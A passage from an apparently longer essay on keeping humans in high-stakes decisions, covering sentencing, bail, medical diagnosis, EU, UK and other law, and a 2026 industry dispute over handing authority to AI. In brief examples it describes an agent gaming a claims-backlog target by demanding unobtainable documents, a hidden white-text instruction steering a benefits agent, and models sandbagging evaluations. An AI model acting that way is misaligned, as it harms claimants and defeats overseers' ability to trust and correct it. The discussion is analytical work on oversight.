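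The hasty official is a problem for anyone who defends human courts as they are. If a judge gives the bookkeeper four minutes and never looks up, she hasn't received the consideration Susienka describes, and it is hard to say what she would lose by going before the machine. This shows that courts often fail to give people the consideration they are owed, but it doesn't refute the claim that courts owe it. Taken seriously, Susienka's argument would require slower courts as well as human ones.

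Huq may be right that discomfort with machine judges would fade among children who grow up with them. But people can also get used to things that wrong them, so the loss of discomfort would be weak evidence that machine judging is acceptable.

Susienka's premise that a machine cannot grasp what is at stake rests on the claim that AI systems lack self-consciousness and the shared vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A judge knows what it is to miss a child's birthday, and could in principle go to prison herself. Susienka also argues that even if AI systems developed such capacities, they would still have no part in the obligations that people have to one another as members of a society. This claim is weaker, and readers who think obligations follow from abilities will not accept it.

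### What keeping the judge would cost

Huq's most practical objection is that human decisions harm people too. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly concludes from his article that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right to a human decision has failed on every ground people offer for it, including dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by other means.

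In the thought experiment, if the country passes 10,000 sentences a year, the courts get 800 wrong and the machine would get 200 wrong. Keeping judges therefore means that 600 more people a year get a sentence that is too long or too short. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to arguments of this type that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of flaws leaves out. That is a fair point about the comparison, but there would still be 600 more wrong sentences a year. Someone who accepts the arguments from accountability and dignity has to say that answering properly to all 10,000 people is worth giving 600 more of them the wrong sentence. Many would say so if judges got 3 sentences in every 100 wrong and the machine got 2, but the position would be hard to defend if judges got 40 wrong.

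Huq thinks machines can make the predictions that courts use in bail and sentencing, but he does not recommend a machine that passes sentence. For now he excludes decisions with an ethical element, "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". He treats this as a technical limit, which the thought experiment removes. His reasoning would then leave little to stop the machine from deciding alone.

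### Power that is not the judge's to give away

The third argument, from legitimacy, concerns who may hold the power to punish at all:

1. The power to punish belongs to the public, who entrust it by law to particular officials.
2. An official may not pass on an entrusted power without permission from those who granted it.
3. A judge who lets the machine sentence alone has passed the power on.
4. So without that permission the machine's sentence has no authority, however accurate it is.

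Being more accurate than a judge does not give a machine the standing to send anyone to prison. People would not accept a sentence from the judge's neighbour either, even if she had a better record than the judge.

Whether a judge has passed their power to a machine depends on how much is left for the machine to decide. The Scottish computer that awards child payments from a checklist is more like a calculator than a deputy. Sentencing leaves a wide range of options, and whoever chooses among them exercises the judge's power.

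The argument's weakness is the phrase "without permission", because Parliament could pass an act authorising the machine, as it did for benefit computers in 1998. A judge who used the machine would then break no trust. To rule out authorised delegation too, the argument needs a reason why a legislature shouldn't give some powers to a machine even by a proper vote.

Danaher worries that under "algocracy", his word for government by algorithm, people lose the ability to understand and take part in the decisions that govern them, and that public power then loses part of its claim to their obedience. The sentencing machine's written reasons would address some of this worry, but they wouldn't give anyone a part in the decision. Defendants, however, have never had much part in sentencing decisions. Huq doubts that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations, but he admits that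 he has no full theory of legitimacy to refute someone who insists that it must.

Another argument is that officials do more than get cases right. Sometimes a judge finds that she can't in good conscience pass the sentence the law requires, says so, and the law changes. Susienka makes this point by citing the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's remark that in a free society any statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. A machine would apply a cruel statute just as it would a decent one. Huq accepts that human discretion can help keep the law open to revision, but replies that a state could put that check somewhere else. For instance, a panel of citizens could review a hundred sentences a month and report to parliament. That might work for a plainly cruel law, but it wouldn't help the people already in prison when the panel meets.

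Huq observes that relying only on machines makes each use of a state power cheaper. At present, a government that wants to imprison ten times as many people needs far more judges, who cost money and may refuse. If a machine did the sentencing, the government would need more electricity instead of more judges. Whether that is bad depends on the government, which is a good reason not to let the one in office decide. This seems to be the best support for the legitimacy argument once parliament has permitted the machine's use, and it holds even if every prison sentence is correct.

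### Which decisions each argument covers

The bookkeeper's sentence makes the three arguments look like a package, because it falls under all of them. Other decisions pull them apart.

| Decision | Accountability | Dignity | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing an offender | Covers | Covers | Covers |
| Refusing a state benefit that a family lives on | Covers | Covers | Covers where the official has discretion |
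| A private insurer refusing to pay for life-saving treatment | Covers | Covers | Does not cover |
| A public grid operator cutting power to one district to save the rest | Covers | Does not cover, as nobody is judging an individual | Covers |
| Setting a country's interest rate | Weak, as it singles nobody out | Does not cover | Covers |
| Awarding a benefit under fixed criteria | Does not cover | Does not cover | Does not cover |

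The arguments also differ in who can set them aside. The court owes the bookkeeper consideration, so if she knows the figures and asks for the machine, the argument from dignity gives the court little reason to refuse her. (Susienka might disagree, because she thinks officials who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity too.) The bookkeeper can't waive accountability in the same way, because her employer and the public also want someone to answer for the sentence, particularly if it is too light. She can't waive legitimacy at all, because only the legislature can permit the delegation, and on the stronger version of that argument even the legislature should not.

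None of the three reasons does much to justify human review of a pricing agent that adds a dollar to each of a million insurance premiums. The company is private, the decision isn't about anyone's life, and no customer loses enough to demand that a person justify the increase to them. If someone ought to check that decision before it takes effect, the reason must be that the machine might get something wrong.

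## Reasons that depend on how good the machine is

The insurer's pricing agent might have added its dollar because it misread a table of repair costs. An employee who checked the new price before it took effect could have stopped the increase. Catching such mistakes is the reason for human review that most people think of first, and it weakens as machines improve. If the agent never misread a table, checking its prices would waste the employee's time. Several reasons for review weaken in this way, some much more slowly than others.

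### Errors on unusual cases

An average error rate can hide where the errors fall. The sentencing machine gets 200 of 10,000 sentences wrong a year. Suppose 300 of the defendants have a brain injury that affects their self-control, the machine's training data included very few such people, and it gets half of their sentences wrong. Then 150 of its 200 errors fall on this group. The published error rate is 2%, but the rate is 50% for defendants with such an injury and about 0.5% for everyone else.

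The court could send those 300 cases to a judge if it knew that brain injuries were the problem, but it may not know. It also can't count on the machine to flag those cases, because current models are prone to overconfidence even when wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues note. A judge who reads every file may notice something odd without knowing in advance what to look for.

This reason holds only while people handle unusual cases better than machines do. Judges rarely see brain injuries either, and a judge who notices that a case is unusual may still decide it badly.

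### The same flaw in every case

Different judges make different mistakes, but a machine applies any flaw it has to everyone. If a software update makes the sentencing machine ignore money that a thief has already repaid, every defendant who repaid gets too long a sentence from then on.

Two machines could each get an average of 200 out of 10,000 criminal sentences wrong per year but fail in different ways. The first machine's errors are independent of one another, so its yearly total is nearly always between 170 and 230. The second makes no errors in most years, but each year it has a 1-in-50 chance of a fault that makes all 10,000 sentences wrong, far more than any appeal court could rehear.

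On the other hand, a shared flaw is easier to repair. Once someone finds the faulty update, the court can search for everyone who repaid and recalculate their sentences, whereas it would have to find 800 unrelated mistakes by judges one at a time. The danger is in the weeks before anyone notices the flaw, and having a judge review each case may not shorten that time. A judge who opens one file sees three years for a theft, which is within the normal range. The flaw is visible only across many cases, as a four-month jump in the average sentence for people who repaid. The risk of a shared flaw is therefore a better reason to monitor sentences across many cases, and to try the machine in one district first, than to put a judge in every case.

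### An agent with the wrong goal

An agent can meet its objective in a way nobody wanted. Suppose a benefits office tells its agent to reduce the number of open claims. The agent finds that the quickest way is to ask for a document few families can find, then close the claim when it doesn't arrive. The backlog shrinks, so the agent does very well by the office's own figures. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification, where designers give a system an imperfect objective, from reward hacking, where the system exploits loopholes in the objective to score well. In this example, the office misspecified the objective and the agent exploited the loophole.

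Outsiders can also manipulate an agent. A claimant might hide an instruction in a bank statement, in white text on a white page, telling the agent to treat the income as verified. An official reading the page would see only the figures. If the agent passes its conclusion to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the false figure may reach the payment system without anyone questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They worry that when every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, small departures from what people intended will spread down the chain. They want agents to be able to stop and ask a human when a request is technically safe but ambiguous.

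A good record is weaker evidence about a misaligned agent, meaning one whose goals differ from those people intended, than about one that only makes mistakes. A thousand correct decisions are strong evidence about the next one if the agent's errors are random, but much weaker evidence if it behaves well only while people are testing it. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which frontier models recognised evaluations and strategically underperformed on them. Misbehaviour has also occurred outside experiments. In August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by advanced models of their own that had gone rogue.

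A human check helps against such an agent only if the person checking has another source of information about the case. An official who reads only the agent's summary will learn that the claim was incomplete, but one who phones the family will also hear that nobody could have found the document in ten days.

### Faster than anyone can correct

The damage a faulty agent does before someone stops it depends on how fast it acts and how long people take to notice. Suppose a bank's fraud agent mistakes holiday shopping for theft and freezes 200 accounts a minute. If staff notice after 45 minutes, it has frozen 9,000 accounts. A clerk who made the same mistake but froze one account every five minutes would have frozen nine. If the agent went wrong a hundredth as often as the clerk, it would still wrongly freeze ten times as many accounts in the long run. This reason for human involvement therefore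 weakens only if machines' reliability improves faster than their speed.

Instead of having a person approve each freeze, though, the bank could let the agent make up to 20 an hour and require someone to review those before it makes any more. A cap like this doesn't work where a delay would defeat the purpose, as with the gun that shoots down missiles.

### Why permanence makes waiting worthwhile

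All of these failures are worse when nobody can undo the result. The argument from irreversibility explains why that favours waiting for a person:

1. The agent may be wrong about a case, and people are unsure how often it is wrong.
2. If they wait before acting, they may learn something about the case or about the agent.
3. If they act at once and the effects are reversible, they can still use what they learn later, by undoing the decision.
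4. If they act at once and the effects are permanent, what they learn comes too late for that case.
5. So waiting for a person's judgment is worth more when the effects are permanent, and more again when people know little about the agent.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose a city uses an agent to study photographs of old houses and order fences around some and the demolition of others. In summer tests, the agent was wrong 2% of the time on both kinds of order, but in winter it mistakes damp stains for cracks and is wrong 10% of the time.

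The city lets the agent act alone, and in the first winter month it issues 100 orders of each kind. Complaints from owners then reveal the true error rate. The city takes down the ten fences it put up by mistake and apologises, but it has also demolished ten sound houses. The two kinds of order had the same error rate as each other, both in the tests and in winter, and the city learned of both problems at the same time, yet it could correct only the fence errors. If an inspector had visited each house before demolition, the city would have learned about the damp stains while the houses were still standing.

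If the city had known the winter error rate from years of records, it would have learned nothing about the agent by waiting. A visit could still have saved a particular house, but that is a smaller benefit. So uncertainty about the error rate matters separately from the permanence of the decision, and there is more reason to delay a new agent's decisions than those of an old agent with the same measured accuracy.

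The second step of the argument may not hold. Nobody learns anything when a file sits in a queue for a week and an official then approves it unread. The city might learn more by writing to the owner and waiting 28 days for a reply than by having an official glance at the file.

The argument also assumes that delay does less permanent harm than a wrong decision. If a house is about to collapse onto a school, people may die during the week spent waiting for an inspector. A patient with internal bleeding may also die waiting for a decision. In these cases inaction is the irreversible choice, so the argument supports giving the decision to whoever can make it soonest.

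### When the machine decides better

The strongest reply to these arguments is that if good evidence shows a machine makes some high-impact decision better than people do, a law reserving that decision for a person raises the chance of a severe mistake. Nobody can name the victims beforehand, but they include patients whose disease a doctor missed and defendants held in jail who would have come to court. Death from a missed diagnosis is as permanent as death from a machine's error. Whatever doubts people have about the machine, they are unsure about the doctor too. And if human judges treat one group more harshly than another, reserving decisions for them preserves the unfairness. On this view, anyone who defends the rule has to say how many avoidable deaths or unjust detentions they would accept to keep it.

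The best-known evidence for this objection comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. It predicted what the paper calls crime, mainly missed court dates, among defendants released before trial. In simulations, following the model instead of the judges cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The model could do this while reducing racial disparities. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest.

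Such a study is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, and had the model pick more of them to jail until it was as strict as the strict judges. The model's choices led to less crime than the strict judges' choices did. A judge may also care about things the model didn't predict, such as whether a defendant's children have anyone else to look after them, so the comparison is fairest to judges whose main concern is who will turn up in court.

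Much newer evidence comes from medicine. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system named the right disease in 83% of them. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

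These results especially weaken the argument from unusual cases. Journals publish such cases because they baffled someone, and the machine's lead was larger on them than on ordinary cases.

Having a doctor check the machine's answers, rather than replace it, helps only if the doctor can tell which answers are wrong. Out of 100 hard cases, the machine gets 17 wrong. If the doctor corrects 10 of those but also overrules 15 correct answers, accuracy falls from 83% to 78%. A doctor who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve the results, but only by correcting more errors than they introduce.

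### What simulated cases show

In the hard cases described in the preprint of the Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system or the physician begins with little information, then chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals information on request. This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, since deciding what to ask is often the hard part. MAI-DxO makes these decisions by simulating a panel of clinical experts working on the case together, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

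The study is good evidence that the system identifies diseases more often than a general physician working alone when accurate answers are available on request. Patients are less reliable than the Gatekeeper, since they forget when the pain started or don't mention how much they drink. The simulation also leaves out the harm to patients who deteriorate while waiting for a scan or suffer complications from an unnecessary biopsy. EconoTimes points out that Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists, who would normally see such patients, and that the simulation did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes.

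Diagnosing a disease is also only part of deciding how to treat it. After a different *Science* study in April 2026, a press release announced that AI had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected that the model had only given second opinions on possible diagnoses and hadn't managed any patients in real time. Before removing an organ, a surgeon needs to know which other diseases remain possible. General-purpose models seem weaker at this. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an evaluation of 21 of them on 29 standardised cases, in which all reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the alternatives. MAI-DxO may be better at it,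 because it is designed to keep several possibilities open.

The bail study, by contrast, used data on what real defendants did. But no court let the model decide, so the study couldn't show how lawyers, police or defendants would have acted differently if one had.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians reach independently. This would address the concern about the Gatekeeper, but it would not show what happens when the system's decision is the one that takes effect.

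### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the objection became a public quarrel between AI companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more intelligent than people. Mills attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions. As Mills describes the reasoning, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep those decisions for themselves. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people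 would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made those decisions less well.

Executives at other companies rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that many people in AI safety circles expected a handover, though not all of them welcomed it. A month earlier, Ball had said in a lecture that people share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”...*). The better-decider objection depends on a handover being good, and the belief that it is inevitable doesn't support that.

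Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports for Newsweek that Amodei accused the coverage of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting an AI system complete a task. His view is mixed on tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more autonomy in many such cases "will save a lot of lives". Anthropic told Axios that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

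Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) observed that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that readers can still reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

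The chief executives disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same two words about handing governance to AI (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. OpenAI followed on 30 November with a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

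Amodei's distinction doesn't settle the decisions at issue here. Ruling on bail is a task with a defined start and end, but it is also a small act of government, as is refusing a benefit. The remark about life-critical cases is harder to reconcile with a rule that humans must decide, because it would mean handing some of the highest-stakes decisions to machines first. Amodei wants to keep governance human because he thinks society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that reason would hold however good the machine was. But he warns against AI systems building their successors with too little supervision because their abilities could grow faster than people can adapt.

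### What would justify relaxing the rule

The reasons in this section support a rule that people should relax as the evidence comes in, one kind of decision at a time. None of these reasons applies if a machine makes fewer serious errors than the people it would replace, including on rare cases, and staff can catch its failures in time. Tomašev and colleagues, drawing on organisational theory, similarly argue that the amount of oversight should match the task and change with it.

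The evidence has to come from real cases. A sensible first stage is to record the machine's decisions without acting on them while people make the actual decisions, as in the planned Boston study, and then follow what happens to the patients. Evaluators should report rare cases separately from common ones, and harmless errors separately from ruinous ones. They should also measure how well people decide under their actual working conditions, including the judge who has four minutes per file.

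Ruling out rare disasters takes many cases. If a system has made no catastrophic error in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 304 cases without a catastrophe, that upper limit is about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such cases. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the system stays the same, so they don't hold if a shared flaw links the errors or an update changes the system.

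Accuracy figures are little help in detecting misalignment or manipulation, so those need other tests. Outside testers should try to trick the agent and watch how it behaves when it has no sign that anyone is evaluating it. An organisation can also plant a fault in a controlled trial and time how long staff take to find it and reverse its effects. If a bank's fraud team takes 45 minutes to notice a planted error, the bank can set a safe limit on how many accounts the agent may freeze in that time.

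For some decisions, people can never collect this evidence. Scientists might one day ask an agent whether to release an engineered mosquito that would spread through the whole wild population. Nobody can make that decision 30,000 times and count how often it ends in disaster. A rule that people must make such decisions could therefore last indefinitely, even though its only justification is that the machine might be wrong.

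Relaxing the rule can also be irreversible. If a court system delegates bail decisions to a machine and stops training judges to make them, then discovers a flaw ten years later, it may have nobody left who can take the work back. To keep that option, the court would have to keep giving judges some bail cases and accept the extra errors they make.

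## Decisions about individuals that the law reserves for people

France began reserving decisions for people in 1978, in Article 2 of its data protection law, which covered decisions that assess someone's conduct. A court could not base such a decision, even partly, on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. A judge sentencing someone for theft therefore had to ignore the profile, but a bank manager could consider it, along with other information, when deciding whether to refuse that person a loan.

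The European Union adopted a milder version in 1995. Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on an automated evaluation of personal qualities, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The directive had no special rule for courts. When the European Commission explained its 1992 draft, it worried that a computer's results look so objective that officials may give them too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. But the rule applied only when no official took part in the decision, so it did little about officials who trusted the computer too much.

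When a computer made decisions about contracts, such as bank loans, the directive required safeguards only for customers who didn't get what they had asked for. These safeguards could include a chance for customers to put their side. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, dropped this distinction.

Other legislatures have taken the same approach. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty of them, all proposed or enacted legislation, restrict solely automated decisions.

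### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that this right works as a general prohibition, which applies even if the individual concerned never invokes it. An organisation must therefore have a person review the case before the decision becomes final. The EU's top court read Article 22 the same way in SCHUFA.

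The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person explicitly consents.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must set out the safeguards, which Article 22 doesn't list. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent to using that data or a substantial public interest set out in law.

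In all three cases a machine can make the decision before any person looks at it. Suppose an online lender relies on the contract exception and its software refuses 1,000 applications. If 30 applicants ask for a human review, an employee has to reconsider those 30, but the lender complies with Article 22 even though nobody there looks at the other 970. The article therefore prohibits full delegation in general but permits it for what may be a large share of commercial decisions, with a right to human review afterwards.

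Article 22 also doesn't apply to criminal justice, so it would not have protected the bookkeeper from the sentencing machine. A separate EU directive covers the police and criminal courts. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention. A member state could therefore permit machine sentencing without breaching EU data protection law. The right to a fair hearing before a tribunal would probably prevent this, but that right is not part of data protection law.

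### The pending change to the contract exception

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would turn Article 22 from a right with exceptions into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

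The second change matters more in practice. At present, a lender with enough staff to review every application may struggle to show that full automation is necessary. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to past court cases. In one, four drivers sued Uber after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. According to the study, Uber could argue under the amendment that no human intervention was needed, because automated fraud detection was necessary for its contract with the drivers.

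No court has tested that reply, and the drivers would still have a right to human intervention afterwards. But a driver who has to ask for a review has already lost access to work, and may lose weeks of income before anyone answers. The proposal could also make it harder to prepare a challenge. According to Turki, a company could resist a worker's request for their own data by arguing that the worker wants it for an employment dispute rather than for data protection.

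Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council had dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, again worded Article 22 as a right, but its preamble kept the statement that an organisation may automate a contract decision even though a human could also take it. A draft negotiating mandate from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contained the same statement. Under these drafts, full automation would formally remain the exception, but companies could use that exception more easily.

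The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations on the final text can start once the European Parliament agrees its own position. Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

### Britain permits first and reviews later

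The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D came into force in February 2026. Article 22A again limits the rules to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22B keeps a prohibition, with exceptions, for decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation may fully automate nearly all other decisions if it follows the safeguards in Article 22C. Article 22D lets ministers adjust the scheme by regulation, including by specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement.

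A recruitment firm whose software rejects 5,000 applicants a week without using sensitive data would face different rules in the EU and Britain. In the EU, the firm would have to show that the rejections fall under one of the three exceptions before it starts. In Britain, it would need only an ordinary legal ground for using personal data, such as a legitimate business interest that the applicants' own interests don't outweigh. It would then have to give applicants information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

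British law changes little for someone whose case falls under an EU exception, because both systems offer human review after the decision. In other cases, EU law requires the organisation to justify deciding without human involvement, whereas British law leaves it to the rejected applicant to ask for human review.

The British design makes sense if human judgment is meant to correct mistakes, and if the person affected can recognise a mistake and someone can reverse it in time. A shopper refused store credit because of a mistyped address may well be able to spot the error and have it fixed in time, but an applicant whom the software ranked too low may never suspect a mistake. The design also does little to satisfy the arguments from accountability and dignity, which require someone to judge the case before the decision takes effect.

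### Systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, mainly governs how high-risk systems are designed, rather than requiring people to make high-risk decisions. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

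A benefits agency might meet these duties by having a trained supervisor who watches a dashboard and can halt the system, even if the system sends out refusals that nobody has read. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, so a regulator might find this arrangement too weak for refusals, but the article does not generally require a person to decide each case. Article 22 of the GDPR, which also applies alongside the AI Act, mostly determines whether the agency may send refusals unread.

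The AI Act comes closest to reserving a decision for people in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a railway station with a database. Article 14(5) forbids the user to act on a match unless at least two competent and trained people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 faces a day and wrongly match one in 10,000 to a wanted person, producing ten false matches a day. If one officer checks each match and wrongly confirms a tenth of the false ones, the police stop one innocent person a day. A second, equally accurate officer would cut that to one every ten days if the two officers' mistakes were independent, which they probably won't be if both are looking at the same blurred photograph.

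EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Since these authorities are the most likely users, the exemption could remove much of the rule. Even then, the AI Act forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person and are based solely on the output of a real-time identification system. It places a similar limit on police searches of recorded footage.

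Under Recital 61 of the AI Act, AI may support judges but not replace them, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals are part of the Act's preamble and guide interpretation, but create no duties by themselves. The binding text classifies AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but does not forbid courts from adopting whatever such a system suggests.

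The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June, Parliament and the Council formally adopted an amendment that delays them, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) reported. The rules for listed areas such as employment and migration, along with the two-person check, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys apply from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

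### Drawing the line around courts

The GDPR and its British successor single out decisions by how much they affect someone. Other laws use different criteria, which show what lawmakers thought a person was needed for.

Article 47 of the current version of France's 1978 law still bans courts from basing decisions on computer profiles of a person's personality. The ban is stricter than Article 22 because it applies even when a judge makes the decision, and neither a contract nor consent can lift it. A court could not base its decision on a favourable profile even if the defendant asked it to.

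The ban applies however good the profile is, so accuracy is probably not the reason for it. The arguments from legitimacy and dignity fit the rule much better. But the ban has the drawback that the New York bail study measured. Even if a risk score would help judges release more people without any increase in missed court dates, French judges can't rely on it if it evaluates the defendant's personality.

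A rule that covers only courts leaves out officials elsewhere who hold similar power. A prosecutor who offers a plea bargain may have more influence over the outcome of a case than the judge who approves it, and an immigration official can order someone's removal from the country. France addressed one such gap with a 2019 law that bars online mediation and arbitration services from relying solely on automated processing, so a company can't avoid the rule for courts by selling automated decisions as private dispute resolution.

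### Drawing the line around bad news

California reserves adverse decisions about medical necessity for clinicians. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software that a health insurer uses to review treatment may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

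Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to pay for a knee replacement. The software can approve the request within seconds if it finds that the insurer's criteria are met, but otherwise a clinician has to take over. Scotland's child payments have the same asymmetry, but the condition on who the human must be is stricter here, so an insurer could not comply by having a call-centre worker confirm the refusals.

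The reason seems to be both accountability and caution about errors. A denial deliberately leaves a particular patient worse off, so someone should be able to answer for it. A wrong denial can also do permanent harm, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. The insurer saves money whenever it refuses, so it has a motive to tolerate software that refuses too often.

The rule does not cover refusals made on grounds other than medical necessity, such as when the policy excludes a treatment altogether or the insurer rejects a claim because of a billing code. Federal law also largely exempts health plans from state insurance rules when employers fund the plans themselves.

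A more general weakness is that a decision in the applicant's favour can harm someone else. If a machine wrongly grants a gun licence to a violent man, his neighbours bear the risk. Approval can also harm the applicant, as when an unnecessary knee replacement leads to an infection. The distinction between approval and refusal disappears when people compete for something scarce. If a hospital has one donor liver and five suitable patients, giving it to one means refusing the other four.

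### Drawing the line around discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between lawful outcomes, such as closing a dirty restaurant or giving it a month to improve. It has a margin of assessment when it must apply a standard that calls for judgment, such as whether a candidate is suited to the civil service. A car registration involves neither if the documents are in order, so a computer can issue it.

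Finland has had a similar rule since 2023. Its authorities may automate only matters that need no case-by-case consideration, using rules people drew up in advance. A person must generally be able to have the decision reviewed free of charge, but the authority need not offer a review when it grants the whole request and the decision affects nobody else.

Green's account of discretion explains why lawmakers might reserve discretionary decisions for people. Public policies often have vague or conflicting aims, and officials need discretion to reconcile them in a particular person's circumstances. Delegating that discretion to a machine raises a problem of legitimacy, because officials would be passing on a power entrusted to them. This problem doesn't arise where the law leaves officials no choice.

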